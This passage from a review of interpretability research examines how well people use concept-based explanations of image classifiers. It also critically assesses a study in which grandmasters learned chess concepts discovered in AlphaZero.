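The eight-feature formula helped its readers even less. It was just as faithful, and every line was readable, but in the first two experiments the people who saw it were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, worse even than people who had seen only the outputs. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than their main results, but the difference appeared in both experiments. A description of a neural network would need far more than eight numbers.

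### How many concepts people can use

Descriptions in terms of concepts replace such numbers with familiar words. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested these on a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Such an explanation gives each concept a weight for each scene and adds up the weights of the concepts present in the photograph. In one explanation of "bedroom", a bed has a weight of +4.2 and a sofa −1.3, so a photograph with both scores 2.9 for "bedroom" before the other 35 concepts are counted.

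Researchers recruited 125 people online and divided them into four groups. Three groups ticked which concepts they could see in a photograph, from a list of 8, 16 or 32. As they ticked, a computer added up the weights for each of four possible scenes. The fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example photographs for each scene. Everyone had to say which scene the network had chosen.

| What people saw | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised | Network's answer predicted |
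|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

Guessing would give 25%, so all four groups had learned something. But people scored less than five points higher with the concepts than with the examples, and the concepts took longer to use. Individual scores had standard deviations of 22 to 30 points, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

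The test also favoured the concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which ticking the correct concepts would lead to the network's answer, and for the three concept groups they counted the highest-scoring scene as the person's prediction. A person who recognised every concept would therefore have scored 100% without understanding anything about the network. The errors came from failing to notice a lamp or a cushion, which shows that even concepts with ordinary names can be hard to apply to a real picture.

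Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. The share of concepts that people recognised fell by a little over half a standard deviation between 8 and 32 concepts, but the limit of 32 comes mainly from a question about preferences. When people were shown the accuracy at each length, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. Their predictions were about as good with 32 concepts as with 8, and nobody made predictions with a longer list. The true limit could be higher or lower, and probably depends on whether people have to check every item.

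Real explanations often exceed the limit, whatever it is. The methods Ramaswamy and colleagues reviewed used between 112 and 1,197 concepts. In the main GPT-2 autoencoders, 64 features are active at once.

### The choice of example images

A reader of such an explanation also needs to know where its concepts came from. Researchers connect a network to concepts by running it on a collection of photographs in which people have labelled objects such as beds and dogs. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with two standard collections, ADE20k and Pascal, and got very different results.

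With ADE20k, the concepts that mattered for recognising a hockey arena included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink. With Pascal, they were a plaything and a road. A dog was important for recognising a cornfield in one explanation but absent from the other. The researchers also labelled 123 single neurons with each dataset, and 60 of them got very different labels. One neuron was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

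The network was the same throughout, so the differences had to come from the photographs. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal photographs and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones, and a collection without ice rinks can't be used to connect anything to ice rinks. The differences remained for concepts that both collections covered well. For 32 of these concepts, the researchers used each collection to find the direction in the network's activations that best detected the concept. The two directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.08, so they were almost perpendicular, although each detected the concept well in its own collection.

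Some of these explanations may also imply the wrong order of events. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" suggests that the network first recognises the fittings and then infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a network's features and found that toilets and showers were harder to detect than bathrooms. The typical concept scored 7.6% out of a possible 100%, and the typical scene 37.5%. This doesn't prove that the network ignores toilets, but a reader who thinks it identifies the room from its fittings may well be mistaken. That reader could still score well on a prediction test, as long as the test photographs resembled the ones used to produce the explanation.

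### Finding ideas in AlphaZero

In all of these experiments, the people already knew the concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, asked whether people can learn a concept that a network has and they lack. This is the study that Hewitt and co-authors cite in their case for new words. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and it plays better than any person. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers looked for concepts in the network as follows:

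1. They took positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. Choosing the right move there probably depends on something that the program learned late in training.
2. For each position, they took the line of play that the search preferred and an inferior line, and recorded the network's activations at each step of both.
3. They looked for a direction v that scores higher on the preferred line than on the inferior one at every step. Among the directions that do this, they chose the one with the smallest total size, Σ|vᵢ|, which makes most of its entries zero.

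If the activations at step t are z⁺ₜ for the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for the inferior one, the condition in step 3 is

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t.

The inequality needs some margin in practice, because an all-zero v would otherwise satisfy it. Suppose the preferred line gives (3, 2) and then (4, 1), and the inferior line gives (1, 2) and then (2, 3). The direction (1, 0) works, since 3 is more than 1 and 4 is more than 2. The direction (0, 1) fails, because the scores are equal at the first step and the inferior line scores higher at the second. For plans meant to avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

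Most directions found this way are uninteresting. Many fit only one position or correspond to something every chess player knows. Schut and colleagues therefore filtered the directions for teachability and novelty.

The teachability filter tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each candidate. For each direction, the researchers collected positions that satisfied its condition and found an earlier version that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of them. They trained this earlier version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

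To measure novelty, they ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and extracted the main patterns of activation from each set of games. They then tried to rebuild each direction from each set of patterns separately. A direction passed only if AlphaZero's patterns gave a smaller error, no matter how many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. Passing is only indirect evidence that an idea is new to people, because grandmasters may know ideas that rarely come up in their games.

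### Four grandmasters and 52 puzzles

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, were the pupils in the human test. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In phase 1 they looked for the best move in each position. In phase 2 they saw the same positions again with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In phase 3 they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept, or told them which puzzles belonged together.

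The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), gives the scores as percentages. The counts behind them are small.

| Player | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | As percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0% to 42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33% to 58% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25% to 42% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 38% to 44% |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 | 25% to 46% |

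(The journal version prints 7 of 15 for the fourth player in phase 3, but the 6-point gain beside it fits 7 of 16.)

All four players improved, by 11 puzzles in total, and nearly half of that gain came from the first player. One different move would have erased the fourth player's gain. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the ordinary formula can't give less than about 0.3 with this mix of rises and falls. With an error of about 0.3, the gain would still be more than twice its standard error, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it.

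Besides luck, practice could explain the improvement, because the study had no control group that solved a second set of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines. The second set might also have been slightly easier, since the researchers divided the puzzles between phases at random but had only four per phase for each concept. Or the players may have noticed that the answers tended to be strange, quiet moves and started looking for such moves. Schut and colleagues raise this last possibility and reply that players at this level always look for unexpected ideas. Their reply is reasonable but doesn't rule out this explanation.

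Each player studied different concepts, so the researchers could fairly easily have added a control by also testing players on concepts that only others had studied. If players had improved just as much on those, they would have been learning AlphaZero's general style rather than the particular concepts. The researchers did make a similar comparison for the machine pupil.

The scoring was also strict, counting only AlphaZero's move as correct even if another move was nearly as good. According to the preprint, players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move but decided on a different one, so they got no credit even though they had seen the idea. A player could also get credit for choosing the right move for a reason unrelated to the concept.

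### Playing a concept and understanding it

The puzzles for one concept show what the players had to learn. In the first, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened the position of Black's king, which made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen a few moves later. Without that weakness, White would have been losing. In the second puzzle, White made a modest queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice that opened the board near White's own king.

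The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles in phase 1 and two of four in phase 3. But it is hard to say what the two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept is to use short-term tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, and admit that this may not capture it. Many other chess plans would fit this description. The player may have learned something that neither they nor the researchers could put into words.

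Whether that counts as understanding depends on the kind of understanding. Sokol and Flach describe Kulesza and co-authors' distinction between functional and structural understanding. Someone with a functional understanding of a light switch knows that flipping it turns on the light, which is enough to use it. Structural understanding includes knowing that the switch closes a circuit, and this knowledge can be applied to other circuits. The grandmasters' results are evidence of functional understanding. Because the puzzles were new, the grandmasters probably had not only memorised moves, but nobody tested whether they knew why the moves worked.

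A counterfactual test could have shown more. For example, the researchers could have moved Black's pawn and asked whether AlphaZero would still give up the queen. Weld and Bansal ask for this kind of prediction.

It is also unclear whether the players came to understand AlphaZero or only got better at chess, which is an instance of Sullivan's distinction between understanding a model and understanding the world. They never saw the direction v, and they didn't need to know that the program contains a neural network. They could have learned just as much from the lines even if v were only a convenient way to sort positions and AlphaZero's choice of move didn't depend on it.

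### Experts and other readers

The four players rank in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players. Schut and colleagues chose them because only people who already have most of current human knowledge might be able to grasp ideas beyond it. Puzzles suited them because chess players normally train by solving sets of puzzles on a theme. Their success is evidence that at least some people can learn a concept from a superhuman system, but it doesn't show how many others could. An ordinary club player might not see why the queen sacrifice works even after watching it. Schut and colleagues agree that other groups might need a different teaching method.

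In the other experiments too, results from one group of readers may not apply to another. Hase and Bansal recruited students with some technical training because the explanations involved probabilities. Participants in the experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues rated their own knowledge of machine learning at 2.5 out of 5 on average. A developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list of concepts than they did.

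Chess is also an unusually easy subject for this kind of learning. It has one goal and fixed rules, and ratings show who plays well. A general-purpose language model covers law, medicine, poetry and many other subjects, and no one is an expert in all of them. A physician might learn a medical concept from such a model as the chess players did, but would need a reference answer, equivalent to AlphaZero's move, to check whether they had learned it correctly.

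### Feeling that one understands

Besides testing participants, Hase and Bansal asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its answer. LIME and the composite explanation got the best ratings, although the composite had not clearly helped anyone. On the counterfactual tests, they checked whether people did better on the questions whose explanations they had rated highly. For reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. For incomes, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. A weak connection is possible, but ratings, though much easier to collect than test results, are a poor guide to whether people can use an explanation.

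People's stated confidence in a model can also differ from how closely they follow it. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula reported a quarter of a point more confidence in the model, on a five-point scale, than people who saw only the outputs of the eight-feature version, but they followed its predictions no more closely. The difference in confidence didn't reappear in the second experiment.

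Psychologists have found reasons why people might feel that they understand when they don't. Weld and Bansal cite Lombrozo's finding that people prefer explanations with one cause to those with two, even when the one with two causes is more probable. They also cite Koehler's finding that people think a claim is more likely to be true after hearing an explanation for it. Other research found that this effect is stronger when the explanation has the same form as earlier ones.

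These findings matter most for the plain-language descriptions that language models write. These are fluent, and each verbaliser writes all of its own in much the same style. If the psychological results apply here, people will tend to believe the descriptions more with each one they read, including the many claims that the source text doesn't support.
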